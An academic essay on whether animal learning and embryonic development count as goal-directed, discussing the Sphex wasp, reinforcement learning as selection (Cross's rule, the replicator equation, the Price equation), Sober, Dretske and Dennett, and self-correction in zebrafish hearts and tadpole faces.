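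People have long used a story about a digger wasp, *Sphex*, to show that insects are rigid. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and she inspected the burrow every time. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent until someone interferes with it.

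In *The Sphex Story*, the philosopher Fred Keijzer (2013) traced the observations from Fabre's 1879 report to the last experiment in 1985, and found that the results had always been mixed and that endless repetition was not the normal outcome. Fabre himself described another colony where the wasps took the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions. Those wasps changed their behavior within minutes, so selection can't have caused the change.

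Keijzer also questions whether repeating the inspection shows rigidity. An inspection succeeds if it reveals whether the burrow is clear. Moving the cricket delays the wasp but doesn't make the inspection fail. A better test of her sensitivity to success and failure would change what inspecting achieves. For example, experimenters could block some burrows while the wasp was away, leave others clear, and record whether she came to inspect only where it was useful.

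### Taste aversion and imprinting

What a rat learns to avoid depends on the kind of harm it suffers. Garcia and Koelling (1966) let rats drink flavoured water from a spout that produced a flash and a click with each lick. Some rats then became ill, and others received electric shocks. The rats that had been ill later avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, and the rats that had been shocked did the reverse. Drinking had gone badly for both groups, so the bad result alone can't explain why they learned to avoid different things.

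Taste aversion can also form to a food that did no harm. In Adams and Dickinson's experiment, the rats became averse to the food even though an injection had made them ill, much as Natasha blamed blackberries for the effects of acid rain. So taste aversion responds to bad results, but selection has largely determined which results count as bad and what the animal will blame for them. Once formed, the aversion can guide acts that had no part in forming it, as when a rat presses a lever less for the food.

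Imprinting depends even less on success. Soon after hatching, a chick or duckling becomes attached to a conspicuous moving object, normally its mother, and follows it. The object need not feed or warm the bird. Even punishment may not discourage following. Kovach and Hess (1963) found that electric shocks during the sensitive period made young chicks follow an object more. A duckling attached to a moving box has followed the evolved rule correctly, even though the box can't protect it.

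Success and failure start to matter once the bird has something to stay close to. Bateson and Wainwright studied imprinted chicks in an apparatus similar to Hershberger's and, as Hershberger explains, measured the point at which a bird was equally ready to approach either of two objects. In an experiment by Peterson (1960), ducklings learned to peck a key when pecking brought the object they had imprinted on into view. They learned to peck from the results of pecking, but they had not come to want the object that way.

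## Is trial-and-error learning itself a form of selection?

The way Peterson's ducklings learned to peck resembles natural selection, with acts in place of animals. Bauer used this resemblance to explain how a learner can improve without picturing its goal, but some psychologists and philosophers go further and argue that this kind of learning is selection. If they are right, the two routes to fitting behaviour are a single process that works on an animal's acts within its lifetime and on animals across generations. It would then be harder to argue that only one route produces real ends.

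### Acts as a population

The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that all gains in knowledge depend on what he called blind variation and selective retention. This process needs something to produce different trials, something to favour some of them consistently, and something to preserve the favoured ones. A trial is blind, in his sense, if the animal produces it without already knowing that it will work, so trials need not be random. Romeo seems a counterexample, because he sees the wall and goes round it without first walking into it. Campbell answered such cases by arguing that sight is a shortcut produced by earlier trial and error.

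B. F. Skinner argued in "Selection by Consequences" (*Science*, 1981) that consequences shape species through natural selection, individual behaviour through operant learning, and cultures through the success or failure of the groups that practise them. He thought this removed the need to explain behaviour by purposes, since a rat presses a lever because doing so produced food in the past, not because of food to come.

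David Papineau reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Kingsbury quotes his view that to say something is there in order to have an effect is to say that past selection favoured it for having that effect. If learning is a kind of selection, the rat's pressing is there in order to get food, and a learned belief can have a function too.

To treat learning as selection, we have to think of behaviour as a population. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process*, which develops Skinner's idea, compares this with how biologists explain evolution as a change in the make-up of a population. A finch's pecks over a week would be one such population, and the finch learns as the mix of pecks changes.

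In *A general account of selection*, Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001) looked for a definition of selection that would cover genes, antibodies and operant learning without becoming empty. They settled on "repeated cycles of replication, variation and environmental interaction", in which the interaction causes some variants to replicate more than others. The behaviour of a pigeon in a box with a food button seems to fit this definition. The pigeon scratches the floor, turns round and occasionally pecks the button. Only the pecks bring food, and they recur more and more often.

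Hull and his co-authors also point out differences between biological evolution, the immune response and operant learning. Antibodies meet their targets inside the body, whereas most of what selects an animal's acts is outside it. Offspring inherit genes but not the changes that operant learning makes. But all three processes are very wasteful, and Hull and his co-authors think this waste is the main reason they can produce anything new.

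### The same equation

Trial-and-error learning and selection are also alike mathematically. In 1973 the economist John Cross proposed a rule for how payoffs change what a learner does. Suppose a bird can feed at a red patch of flowers or a white one, and p is its chance of choosing red. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the bird chooses red and gets payoff u, p rises by u(1 − p). If it chooses white and gets payoff v, p falls by vp.

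Let red always pay 0.6 and white 0.4, and let p start at 0.2.

| Bird's choice | Chance of this choice | Change in p | New p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.2 | +0.48 | 0.68 |
| White | 0.8 | −0.08 | 0.12 |

The expected change is 0.2 × 0.48 − 0.8 × 0.08, which is 0.032. For any number of acts, the expected change in an act's probability works out as

p(u − ū),

where ū is the average payoff, weighted by how often the bird chooses each act. Here ū is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.44, and 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.44) is again 0.032.

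Now take 1,000 birds with fixed inherited habits. Red is the only patch that 200 of them ever visit, and the other 800 visit only white. Biologists describe how the share x of one type changes with the replicator equation,

dx/dt = x(f − f̄),

where f is the type's fitness, here its rate of growth, and f̄ is the population's average. If the red-feeders grow at a rate of 0.6 and the white-feeders at 0.4, the share of red-feeders rises at a rate of 0.032. In a hundredth of a unit of time, 200 red-feeders become 201.2 on average and 800 white-feeders become 803.2, so the share of red-feeders rises by about 0.00032. A learner that takes steps a hundredth of the size also raises its p by 0.00032 on average at each choice.

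The match is only between averages. After one full-sized step, the learner's p is either 0.68 or 0.12, never 0.232. *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) proved that the learning process converges to the replicator equation as the steps become very small and very frequent. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) illustrated this by simulating pairs of Cross learners playing three standard games against each other. With steps a thousandth of the full size, the learners' choices followed the paths given by the equation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) relies on Börgers and Sarin's theorem to apply the mathematics of evolving populations, including cycles and chaos, to artificial learners that train together.

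Cross's rule also resembles natural selection in having no penalty for failure. A payoff of zero leaves the probabilities unchanged, and even a poor payoff makes the act more likely. Each visit to white lowers the bird's chance of choosing red, although red pays better. White becomes less likely in the long run only because red gains more when the bird chooses it. The learner is still sensitive to success, since a visit to red that pays 0.6 leaves p 0.48 higher than a visit that pays nothing.

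### What the equation leaves out

Suppose most visits now go to red, with the learner's p at 0.8 and 800 of the 1,000 fixed birds being red-feeders. Then the payoffs swap, so that red's payoff is 0.4 and white's is 0.6. The average payoff is 0.44 again, and both formulas give a change of 0.8 × (0.4 − 0.44), or −0.032.

But for the learner, unlike the fixed birds, each choice is a unit of time. If its steps are a hundredth of the full size, it will be choosing red only about half the time after roughly 700 visits, which a bird could make in one season. However many visits they made, 800 of the fixed birds would still go to red until some of the birds died or bred. An experimenter following a single bird could therefore tell the two cases apart, although the equation is the same.

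A learner can also become as rigid as a fixed bird. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) points out that a Cross learner stops changing once p reaches 0 or 1, because it never tries the other act again. Even when p is 0.999, it falls by only about 0.0002 per full-sized step on average after the payoffs are swapped, compared with 0.032 when p is 0.8. To stay adaptable, a learner must occasionally try other acts, much as a population needs new mutations.

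For the same reason, an observer can't predict how a group of learners will change just by counting their visits. Imagine 1,000 Cross learners that each have a p of 0.2, and another 1,000 of which 200 always choose red and 800 always choose white. Both groups make a fifth of their visits to red. If red is more rewarding, the average p rises by 0.032 per choice in the first group but never changes in the second. *Reinforcement learning in population games* (Lahkar and Seymour, 2013) therefore uses a more general equation that tracks how the probabilities are spread among the learners. The replicator equation is a special case of it.

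The equation also fits a process in which nothing reproduces. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) treats it as a rule for updating beliefs on evidence, a reading it credits to Shalizi. Suppose someone gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.2 and its only rival 0.8, then sees evidence that had a 0.6 chance of turning up if the hypothesis was true and 0.4 if the rival was. The hypothesis should now have a probability of 0.12/0.44, or about 0.27. If the 200 red-feeders and 800 white-feeders left young at rates of 0.6 and 0.4 per bird and then died, the red-feeders' share would also be about 0.27. So the shared equation doesn't settle whether learning involves anything like reproduction.

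A defender of the two-level view can accept the example of the swapped payoffs. Like Bauer's bear, the learning bird switches from one act to another without changing either. The example therefore shows at which level the mix changes, but not that the two processes differ in kind.

Whether the level matters then depends on what it takes to have a goal. If responding to success is enough, as Bauer holds, a population can have goals just as a bird can. But on Heyes and Dickinson's view, the bird can want nectar and the population can't, even if the equation fits both well.

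### Learning without selection

Kingsbury argues that much learning does not fit Hull's definition, even with a looser notion of copying than replication usually implies. She first distinguishes selection from sorting. Waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach faster than the hard ones, so mostly hard ones remain. The waves have sorted the rocks, but no rock is hard in order to resist the waves. She thinks hardness could have a function if rocks had offspring that inherited their hardness, and if lasting longer let them have more offspring.

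So selection needs copies. For B to be a copy of A, Kingsbury requires that the two share some properties, that A causes B to exist, and that B would lack some of those properties if A had lacked them. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Last week's food may have given someone the energy to find this week's food, but this week's food is not a copy of it.

Kingsbury concludes that operant learning may well be selection. One objection is that one peck may not be a copy of another. Both may come from a lasting state of the pigeon, as two red blood cells may come from the same bone marrow without either descending from the other. But Kingsbury notes that a mother's heart doesn't directly produce her child's heart either, and hearts are the standard example of things with selected functions.

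Deliberate trial and error is harder to classify. In Kingsbury's example, a gardener supposes that one variety of tomato will do well in untreated soil. It does fairly well, so the gardener next supposes that it will do better in more acid soil, and then better still with added nutrients. Each hypothesis is a modified version of the one before, and the last one works. But once the gardener believes it, they stop modifying it, so the most successful hypothesis in the line has no offspring. Counting each planting as the thing that reproduces avoids this result, but again raises the question of whether one planting is a copy of another.

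Papineau's example of selection in human learning is a child who learns to say "blue" because adults approve when the child says it of blue things. Kingsbury objects that infants sort things by colour at four months, before anyone could reward them for doing so, so the approval could at most teach the child what the word means. She doubts even that, because children learn their first words without such feedback. Here she relies on Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of Skinner's book on language.

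Kingsbury's clearest case of learning without selection is reading that Paris is the capital of France. The reader soon forgets the typeface and where the words were on the page, but need not have considered and rejected any other city. There were no competing variants for a result to favour. Infants also seem to acquire many concepts before they can do much with them, although Kingsbury allows that they might find some ways of sorting things more satisfying than others. She adds that even if selection gave concepts functions, the beliefs built from them wouldn't automatically have functions. If parts of several devices happened to fall together into something that opened cans, each part would keep its function, but the whole would not be for opening cans.

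Artiga adds an example from Carolyn Price. A lion cub that watches older lions may learn how to hunt long before it can hunt, and so before any attempt of its own has succeeded or failed. Artiga agrees that this is not selection. But these cases don't count against treating operant learning as selection, because the cub and the reader of the sentence about Paris had not tried anything yet and so were not responding to their own success or failure. Of the examples discussed here, these two look least like selection, and Bauer's account leaves them out.

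Artiga therefore defends the narrower claim that operant learning, such as Eric's lever-pressing, is a process of selection, even though an evolved mechanism carries it out. If the food stops, Eric presses the lever less often, just as a trait becomes rarer when it no longer helps its bearers.

### Selection without copying

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, answers the problem about copies differently. He suggests it may be better to say that an animal has several dispositions and that reward makes one of them last at the expense of the others, so no disposition has to produce another. He proposes to keep the selected-effect account but drop the requirement of reproduction. On his generalised account, a trait's function is an activity that caused it to reproduce more, or last longer, than its rivals in a population.

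Synapses, the connections between nerve cells, don't reproduce, but the brain keeps some and loses others. Garson thinks that a synapse can acquire a function from the activity that kept it. He applies the same reasoning to an infant who learns that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quiet one.

Garson's main argument is that the generalised account keeps all the advantages that made the original attractive. The effect on the father explains why the infant still cries. If the cry also wakes the neighbours, that is a side effect, because it did not help the habit last. The cry still has its function on a night when the father is out and nobody comes. Since none of this depends on copying, Garson considers it arbitrary to require copying.

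Millikan's derived functions also give most of the same results, since a learned act can get its function from the mechanism that produced it. Roloff quotes Garson, who concedes that her approach would work but finds it inelegant to exclude things that don't reproduce and then bring them back by another route. Garson's and Millikan's accounts disagree about the accidental copy of Eric. On Garson's account, as on Artiga's but not Millikan's, the copy's pressing would acquire the function of getting food once food had made the pressing outlast the copy's other habits.

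One objection is that Kingsbury's rocks now seem to have functions too. Hard rocks last longer because they resist the waves, so resisting waves would be the function of their hardness. The replicator equation also applies to the rocks. If a fifth of them are hard and wear away at a rate of 0.4, while the soft ones wear away at 0.6, the average rate of loss is 0.56. The share of hard rocks then rises at a rate of 0.2 × (0.56 − 0.4), which is again 0.032.

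Garson's answer depends on what counts as a population. *Functions and Populations* defines a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Rocks scattered along a beach are not a population, since a soft rock wears away at the same rate whether or not there is a hard one further along. An animal's acts do affect one another's chances. In Cross's rule, the probabilities of the acts add up to 1, so raising the probability of one act lowers the total probability of the others.

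Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, argues that Garson has no workable notion of a population that excludes rocks. Garson's definition excludes rocks that lie far apart, but on a crowded beach hard stones grind down soft ones, and a boulder can shelter the stones behind it. These stones affect one another's chances of lasting, yet it still seems wrong to say that their hardness is for anything. An earlier version of Garson's definition required the population to be biological. That would exclude the stones on any beach, but it faces the same difficulty as excluding Bedau's crystals because they are not alive.

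## Does selection explain individuals or only populations?

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that natural selection can explain why a trait is common in a population, but not why any particular individual has it. Similarly, waves that wear away soft stones explain why hard stones cover a beach, but not why any particular stone is hard. If Sober is right, lineage-level correction could explain why a population of finches drinks blood without explaining why any one finch does, whereas learning could explain why a single finch does.

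### Sober's classroom

Sober imagines a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why the room is full of readers, but not why Sam, one of the children in it, can read. Sam's parents, teachers and books explain that. Without the rule, Sam would have read just as well, and the room would have contained some non-readers too.

On Sober's view, selection acts like the admission rule. It explains why long beaks are common on an island, where finches with short beaks left fewer young, but not why a particular finch has a long beak, which is explained by that finch's genes and growth. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, notes that Sober was contrasting Darwin's theory with earlier ones, especially Lamarck's. In Lamarck's theory, giraffes as a group get longer necks because individual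 giraffes do, while in Darwin's the group can change even if no individual does.

Karen Neander replied in 1988 that the classroom example omits the cumulative effect of selection. Admitting Sam has no effect on what later children are like, but selection affects which variants arise later. *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* restates her argument with an imaginary species in which every organism has a single parent. Its members first had the genes A1, B1 and C1. A mutation turned A1 into A2, which spread to the whole species before another mutation turned B1 into B2. B2 then spread, and C2 arose and spread in the same way. Together the three new genes produce a trait. We can partly explain why an organism has the trait by describing its development, and we explain more if we add that it inherited the genes from its parent. Neander thinks the explanation becomes more complete as it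 goes further back, and that it eventually has to include the selection that spread the earlier mutations.

Suppose, for example, that B1 mutates to B2 in one birth in a million, and the species has a million births in each generation. If only one newborn per generation has A2, the mutation will occur alongside A2 about once in a million generations, but if every newborn has A2, it will do so about once per generation. By spreading A2, selection has made the combination a million times more likely.

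Helgeson agrees that selection does more than remove the unfit, but doesn't think Sober's argument ever denied it.

### Whether it would have been the same animal

As Helgeson states it, Sober's claim is that selection may explain why a long-beaked finch exists instead of a different finch with a short beak. But it can't explain why this particular finch has a long beak instead of a short one, because if selection had favoured short beaks for the past hundred generations, this finch would never have hatched.

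In his 1995 reply to Neander, Sober imagines two asexual organisms, one with trait b and the other with trait B. Selection favours b, so the first organism survives and has an offspring with b. If selection had favoured B, the second would have survived and had an offspring with B. Selection explains why one offspring exists and not the other, but they are different organisms, so it doesn't explain why either has its trait.

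Mohan Matthen (1999) asked what justifies Sober in counting the offspring in two possible histories as two organisms rather than one. In Matthen's version of the case, the organisms reproduce sexually, and a change in selection changes which mate one of them finds. One parent is the same in both histories, but the offspring's genes are bb in one and Bb in the other. Joel Pust (2001) traced Sober's answer to origin essentialism, the view that an organism could not have had different parents. Critics have treated this as a serious weakness because it makes Sober's conclusion about biology depend on a disputable claim about identity.

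Helgeson argues that Sober's critics need a claim about identity as well. To show that selection explains why this finch has a long beak instead of a short one, they have to describe a history in which the same finch has a short beak, and say what makes it the same finch. In everyday cases, individuals are the same because they are continuous over time. Helgeson took the subway to work one day and arrived at nine. Walking would have meant arriving at half past nine. The imagined walker is still Helgeson because both histories continue from the same person who woke up that morning. But if two histories separate before an animal's conception, nothing continuous links the animal in one history to any animal in the other. Sharing parents isn't enough to make them the same animal, since siblings share parents too.

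The two sides may be answering different questions. Neander and others often ask only why an organism has a trait, not why it has the trait instead of lacking it. Selection could help answer the first question even if Sober is right about the second. In *What Selection Can and Cannot Explain* (2013), Helgeson had already argued that another critic, Bence Nanay, answers a different question from Sober's in this way.

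Sober's argument threatens the selected-effect account of functions less than it first appears to. For Millikan, a heart has the function of pumping blood only if it exists because earlier hearts pumped blood. Sober can accept that condition, since he grants that selection can explain which individuals exist.

Learning does explain the contrast that Sober says selection can't. Suppose a finch pecked a booby last week, got blood, and pecks again today. If the first peck had drawn no blood, the same finch would have been less likely to peck today. The finch existed before the first peck in both cases, so we don't need a theory of identity to see that its success helps explain why it pecks instead of leaving the booby alone.

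### Two ways to raise an average

An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 separates changes in who is present from changes in the individuals themselves. Let z be an individual's score on some trait, and w the number of successors it has at the next count. Let Δz be the difference between its successors' average score and its own. The change in the population's mean score is then

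Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄,

where w̄ is the mean of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the mean of w times z, minus the mean of w times the mean of z. It is positive when individuals with higher scores tend to have more successors. E(wΔz) is the mean of w times Δz, so it records how far successors differ from the individuals they came from.

Two invented populations each contain four finches, whose skill at drawing blood is 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6. The birds in one population breed and die, and their young have the same skill as their parents. The birds in the other don't breed or die, but practice raises each one's skill by 0.1. Each practising bird counts as having one successor, itself.

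| | Breeding birds | Practising birds |
|---|---|---|
| Successors of each bird (w) | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Change from bird to successor (Δz) | 0 | +0.1 |
| Covariance term | 0.1 | 0 |
| Change term | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mean skill, before and after | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5 |

For the breeding birds, the mean of w times z is (0.2 + 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.8)/4, or 1. Subtracting the product of the means, 2 × 0.4, leaves a covariance of 0.2, and dividing by the mean of 2 successors gives 0.1. The average rises by the same amount in both populations, but no breeding bird became more skilled.

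Sober's classroom fits the same equation. Suppose four children have these scores for reading, and the school admits only the two who score 0.6. If an admitted child counts as one successor and a rejected child as none, the covariance term is 0.2 and the change term is zero. The average score is 0.6 in the classroom and 0.4 among the applicants, although no child has learned anything. If the school had taught the children instead, the improvement would appear in the change term.

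However, a positive change term doesn't prove learning. If each finch had one chick and mutations tended to raise skill by 0.1, the figures would match those for the practising birds. The change term can also be zero when the birds improve with practice, if their chicks start where the parents started and a researcher compares one generation of hatchlings with the next. A positive covariance doesn't prove selection for skill either, because with only four birds, the skilled ones might have had more young by luck.

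Selection can occur even when the mean stays the same. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes a passage in which Richard Lewontin treats variation, heredity and differences in reproduction as sufficient for evolution by natural selection. Suppose the breeding birds' chicks are all 0.1 less skilled than their parents. All three conditions still hold, since skilled birds have more chicks and their chicks are more skilled than other chicks. But the covariance term of +0.1 and the change term of −0.1 cancel, so the mean stays at 0.4.

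The result also depends on what counts as an individual. Suppose the four scores belong to four kinds of peck that one finch tried once each on Monday, and w is how often it repeats each kind on Tuesday. The figures for the breeding birds now describe operant learning, and the whole improvement falls under the covariance term. As in the classroom, reward explains why good pecks have become common but doesn't explain why a given peck was good. But all the pecks belong to one finch, so a change in the population of pecks is a change in an individual. One can therefore accept that trial-and-error learning is a form of selection and still hold that it explains something about the single finch that natural selection doesn't.

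### Dretske's wiring

Fred Dretske, whose earlier work had influenced Sober's argument, used the contrast to decide which behaviour is purposeful. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he considers what reasons add to the workings of nerves and muscles. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the example of raising an arm to turn on a computer. There is surely a neurophysiological explanation of why the arm moves, which seems to leave the person's desire to use the computer with nothing to explain. Dretske distinguishes what triggers a movement now from what structured the nervous system so that this trigger leads to that movement. He thinks reasons can help explain why the nervous system has that structure.

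*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Seeing a red pellet puts the bird's visual system in a certain state. The bird pecks at some pellets while exploring, finds them good to eat, and forms a link between that state and pecking. The link forms partly because the state is correlated with red pellets. If the state had been correlated with red gravel instead, pecking would not have produced food and the bird would not have formed the link. Dretske holds that the state now represents red pellets, that it makes the bird peck because of what it represents, and that the pecking is an action.

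Dretske's contrasting case, in *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999), is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Some internal state of the plant must be correlated with the season and cause the change. Bauer relies on Dretske's remark that the plant would change whether or not any pollinators came, but Dretske's argument also depends on Sober's contrast. Selection explains why there are gilias in which this state causes a change of colour. But in any one gilia, the link is there because of the plant's genes, which would have produced it even if the state had not been correlated with the season in that plant. Dretske requires more for purposeful action, because he holds that "the thinking must explain the doing".

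### Does it matter what did the wiring?

Daniel Dennett criticised this requirement in a paper on Dretske, *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991). As Butlin explains it, the objection is that it isn't clear why the links between surroundings, inner states and behaviour have to come from learning and not from evolution or design. Two finches could have identical nervous systems even though one learned to drink blood and the other hatched with the habit. When they next saw a booby, they would have the same inner states and peck in the same way. If the learner is pecking in order to get blood, it seems arbitrary to deny that the other is too.

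Part of the disagreement is about meaning. Dennett rejects the idea that any mental state has intrinsic meaning, while Dretske distinguished sharply between people and computers. Anyone who shares Dennett's view has little reason to think that learning gives a state a kind of meaning that evolution can't.

The biologist Ernst Mayr did not require learning for goal-directedness either. According to Okasha, Mayr called a process goal-directed if an evolved program guides it to an endpoint. The program can be closed, if the genes fix its instructions, or open, if learning can modify them. Mayr thought most complex animal behaviour comes from open programs. If so, Dretske also has to decide how much of the wiring must come from learning when selection and learning both contribute, as they probably do in the woodpecker finch's tool use.

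Butlin considers two answers to Dennett. One is that without the learning requirement, thermostats and plants would be agents, since a thermostat also has an inner state that correlates with low temperature and turns on the heating. Butlin rightly finds this unsatisfying. It shows that the requirement gives the verdict most people want, but not why learning should matter. Dennett could exclude thermostats for another reason, such as their simplicity.

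The other answer is that an agent needs some independence from the information that went into its original design. Butlin takes this idea from the definition of autonomy in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. The finch that learned its habit relies on information from its own encounters with boobies, while the finch that hatched with the habit relies on information from its ancestors' encounters. Butlin thinks a full defence would need more than this, but accepts the requirement in order to examine a different part of Dretske's theory.

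Sober's contrast adds a good reason to give the learner more credit for its habit. The learner's own past explains why it drinks blood instead of leaving boobies alone, while nothing that happened to the other finch explains why that finch does. But Dennett can accept this and still ask why a difference in the past should change what the two birds are doing now.

Cutting off the blood wouldn't distinguish the finches either. If only the learner stopped pecking, their nervous systems would not have been identical, because only the learner's would contain the means to revise the habit. If they are identical, both finches will stop, and the inherited habit is as open to correction as the learned one. Dretske's requirement doesn't consider whether a habit can still be corrected. It admits a learned habit that no failure could now undo, like that of a Cross learner whose probability of choosing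 red has reached 1, and excludes an inherited habit that would change after a single peck that drew no blood. If ends depend on sensitivity to success and failure, whether the behaviour can still be corrected matters more than what first produced it.

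## Whether embryos correct themselves or inherit the correction

Bauer separates learning from growth by comparing a child learning to walk with a zebrafish embryo forming a heart. A child who leans too far forward falls, and the fall helps explain why the child later balances over the hips. Bauer thinks the embryo doesn't respond if its heart starts to form badly. On this view, good hearts stay common only because selection acts against fish with bad hearts, so the embryo inherits a way of growing that selection has already corrected.

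### The child and the zebrafish heart

Falls may teach the child less than Bauer supposes. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, infants aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour during free play, or about one fall every 139 steps. Ossmy and Han (2024) point out that infants' falls are frequent but trivial. They trained a simulated robot to walk along paths that infants had taken, and it did best on both familiar and new paths when falling carried no penalty. This result comes from one artificial learner, and infants may differ. But Bauer's contrast doesn't depend on penalties, because a child who learned only from the steps that worked would still be sensitive to success, as a Cross learner is.

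The zebrafish heart starts as a straight tube and begins to beat within a day of fertilisation, when the embryo is still small enough for oxygen to reach its tissues without a pump. The early beating seems to help shape the heart. Moving blood drags on the cells that line the tube, and this drag, called shear, can change the cells' shape and which of their genes are active.

In *Intracardiac fluid forces are an essential epigenetic factor for embryonic cardiogenesis* (2003), Hove, Köster and colleagues blocked the flow of blood with microscopic beads. A bead at the heart's entrance lowers both flow and pressure, while a bead at the exit lowers only flow (Natural History), so a defect that follows both kinds of blockage is probably due to the reduced flow. Caltech (2003), where the team worked, reports that shear fell by 90 per cent. Twenty hours later, the hearts in both groups were deformed.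 The valves had not formed properly, the heart tube had not bent to bring its two main chambers side by side, and the third chamber of a normal fish heart was abnormal or missing.

The heart did not compensate for the missing force, so Bauer concludes that the individual fish is insensitive to whether its heart is forming well. He still thinks the process is for making a heart, for the same reason he thinks the shrimp's antennules are for smelling.

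The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Bauer describes the tube as changing shape until shear is as low as it can get. Shear is therefore the signal that guides the process, and the bead removes most of it. A child whose sense of balance was numbed would also have trouble learning to walk, but that wouldn't show that children ignore their falls. The heart also couldn't have dislodged the bead by growing differently.

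Zebrafish hearts respond differently to damage that leaves the blood moving. In *Hemodynamic-mediated endocardial signaling controls in vivo myocardial reprogramming* (2019), Gálvez-Santisteban, Chen and colleagues destroyed muscle cells in the ventricle (the main pumping chamber) of five-day-old larvae. Blood then washed back into the atrium, the chamber that feeds the ventricle. Cells lining the heart detected the disturbed flow and set off a chain of signals. Muscle cells multiplied, and some atrial cells turned into ventricular ones, which doesn't happen in uninjured hearts of that age. After 96 hours the ventricle had regained its tissue and was contracting again. One of the signals peaked at 24 hours and was back to normal by the time the heart had recovered.

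Recovery was worse when the researchers used drugs to stop the heart contracting, and also in mutant larvae with thinner blood. So poor pumping itself helps cause the repair, at least in larvae of this age, and the repair depends on the kind of force that Hove's beads removed. Bauer's fish is more sensitive to failure than he thought, but this doesn't show that a larva would repair its heart better a second time.

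### Development that gets back on course

In 1942 the embryologist C. H. Waddington used the term canalisation for development's tendency to reach the same result despite moderate differences in genes or surroundings. He later pictured development as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. If the ball is pushed a little way up the side of its valley, it rolls back, but a larger push sends it over the ridge into another valley, where it continues to a different end.

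Waddington also showed that selection can reshape the valleys. He heated fruit-fly pupae, and some grew into adults with a gap in one of the small veins that cross the wing. He bred from those flies and repeated the procedure in each generation. After about fourteen generations, a few flies developed the gap without being heated. Waddington's choice of parents, rather than any fly's adjustment to its own failure, had changed the course that development tends to follow, as one would expect if embryos inherit their corrections.

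Tadpoles can recover from larger disturbances. Vandenberg and colleagues (2012) interfered with a pump that moves hydrogen ions across cell membranes in embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. The embryos developed into tadpoles with deformed faces, but over the next few months their jaws and gill arches became closer to normal in shape and position. Some displaced parts moved in ways they do not in normal tadpoles.

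Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, tested the same idea with other treatments. After exposure to the drug thioridazine, the angle between the nostrils and the midline of the face differed from that of untreated tadpoles by more than 10 degrees on average, but by less than 3 a few developmental stages later. Over the same period, the share of treated tadpoles with severely malformed cartilage fell from over 60 per cent to 13 per cent. Ethanol caused milder damage, and the share with severe defects fell from 24 to 12 per cent. Correction was uneven even within one animal, since a tadpole could recover the shape of one eye but not the other.

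Some tadpoles' faces never recovered. At every stage, between 90 and 98 per cent of tadpoles treated with the drug ICI 118,551 had severely malformed or missing cartilage. Pinet and colleagues infer that tadpoles can reshape cartilage but can't make missing pieces. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, found that defects caused by the drug ivermectin also persisted or grew worse. The tadpoles' eyes had a normal shape at first but later became abnormal. Their nerves also developed differently from those of tadpoles that recovered, so damage to the nervous system may help prevent correction.

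Planarian flatworms can regrow a whole body from a small piece. *Counting with Cilia* describes how the biologist Michael Levin and his collaborators altered ion channels in regenerating worms, which changed the electrical signals between cells but not the genes. The worms grew a second head where the tail should have been. When the experimenters cut these worms again, the pieces grew into two-headed worms without further treatment.

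### Whether cells pursue a target form

Levin thinks that in such cases groups of cells pursue a goal. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, he points out that a salamander regrows a limb from wherever it was cut and stops when the limb is complete. He argues that the cells cannot be following a fixed list of steps, since they reach the same form from different starting points, and concludes that they pass James's test for mind, a fixed end with varying means. *Bioelectric networks* adds the example of newt kidney tubules. When the cells are artificially large, fewer of them make up a tubule of the usual size, and when they are enormous, a single cell bends round on itself to form the tube.

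However, a marble in a bowl also reaches a fixed end by varying means. Bauer argues that compensation alone can't show whether a system represents its end or has a set of ready-made responses. One has to find out how it produces the behaviour. His example is a termite mound, which looks as if it needs a plan, although each termite responds only to what is in front of it. Termites drop mud balls where the chemical trace from earlier balls is strongest, so columns form. The scent of a neighbouring column leads them to add mud to the side that faces it, and the columns lean together until they meet in an arch.

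Limb regeneration may work in a similar way. When experimenters graft the growing tip of a left limb onto the stump of a right one, the animal often grows extra limbs. In 1976 Vernon French, Peter Bryant and Susan Bryant explained this by a local rule, under which cells next to the wrong neighbours multiply until they have filled in the missing positions between them. Cells following this rule after an ordinary cut regrow one complete limb and then stop, because no positions are missing. The same rule leads them to grow extra limbs after the graft, though these aren't part of any target form. Levin could reply that the cells have a target and sometimes get stuck before reaching it, which he allows can happen to less capable systems. But then he needs evidence of the target other than where the cells end up.

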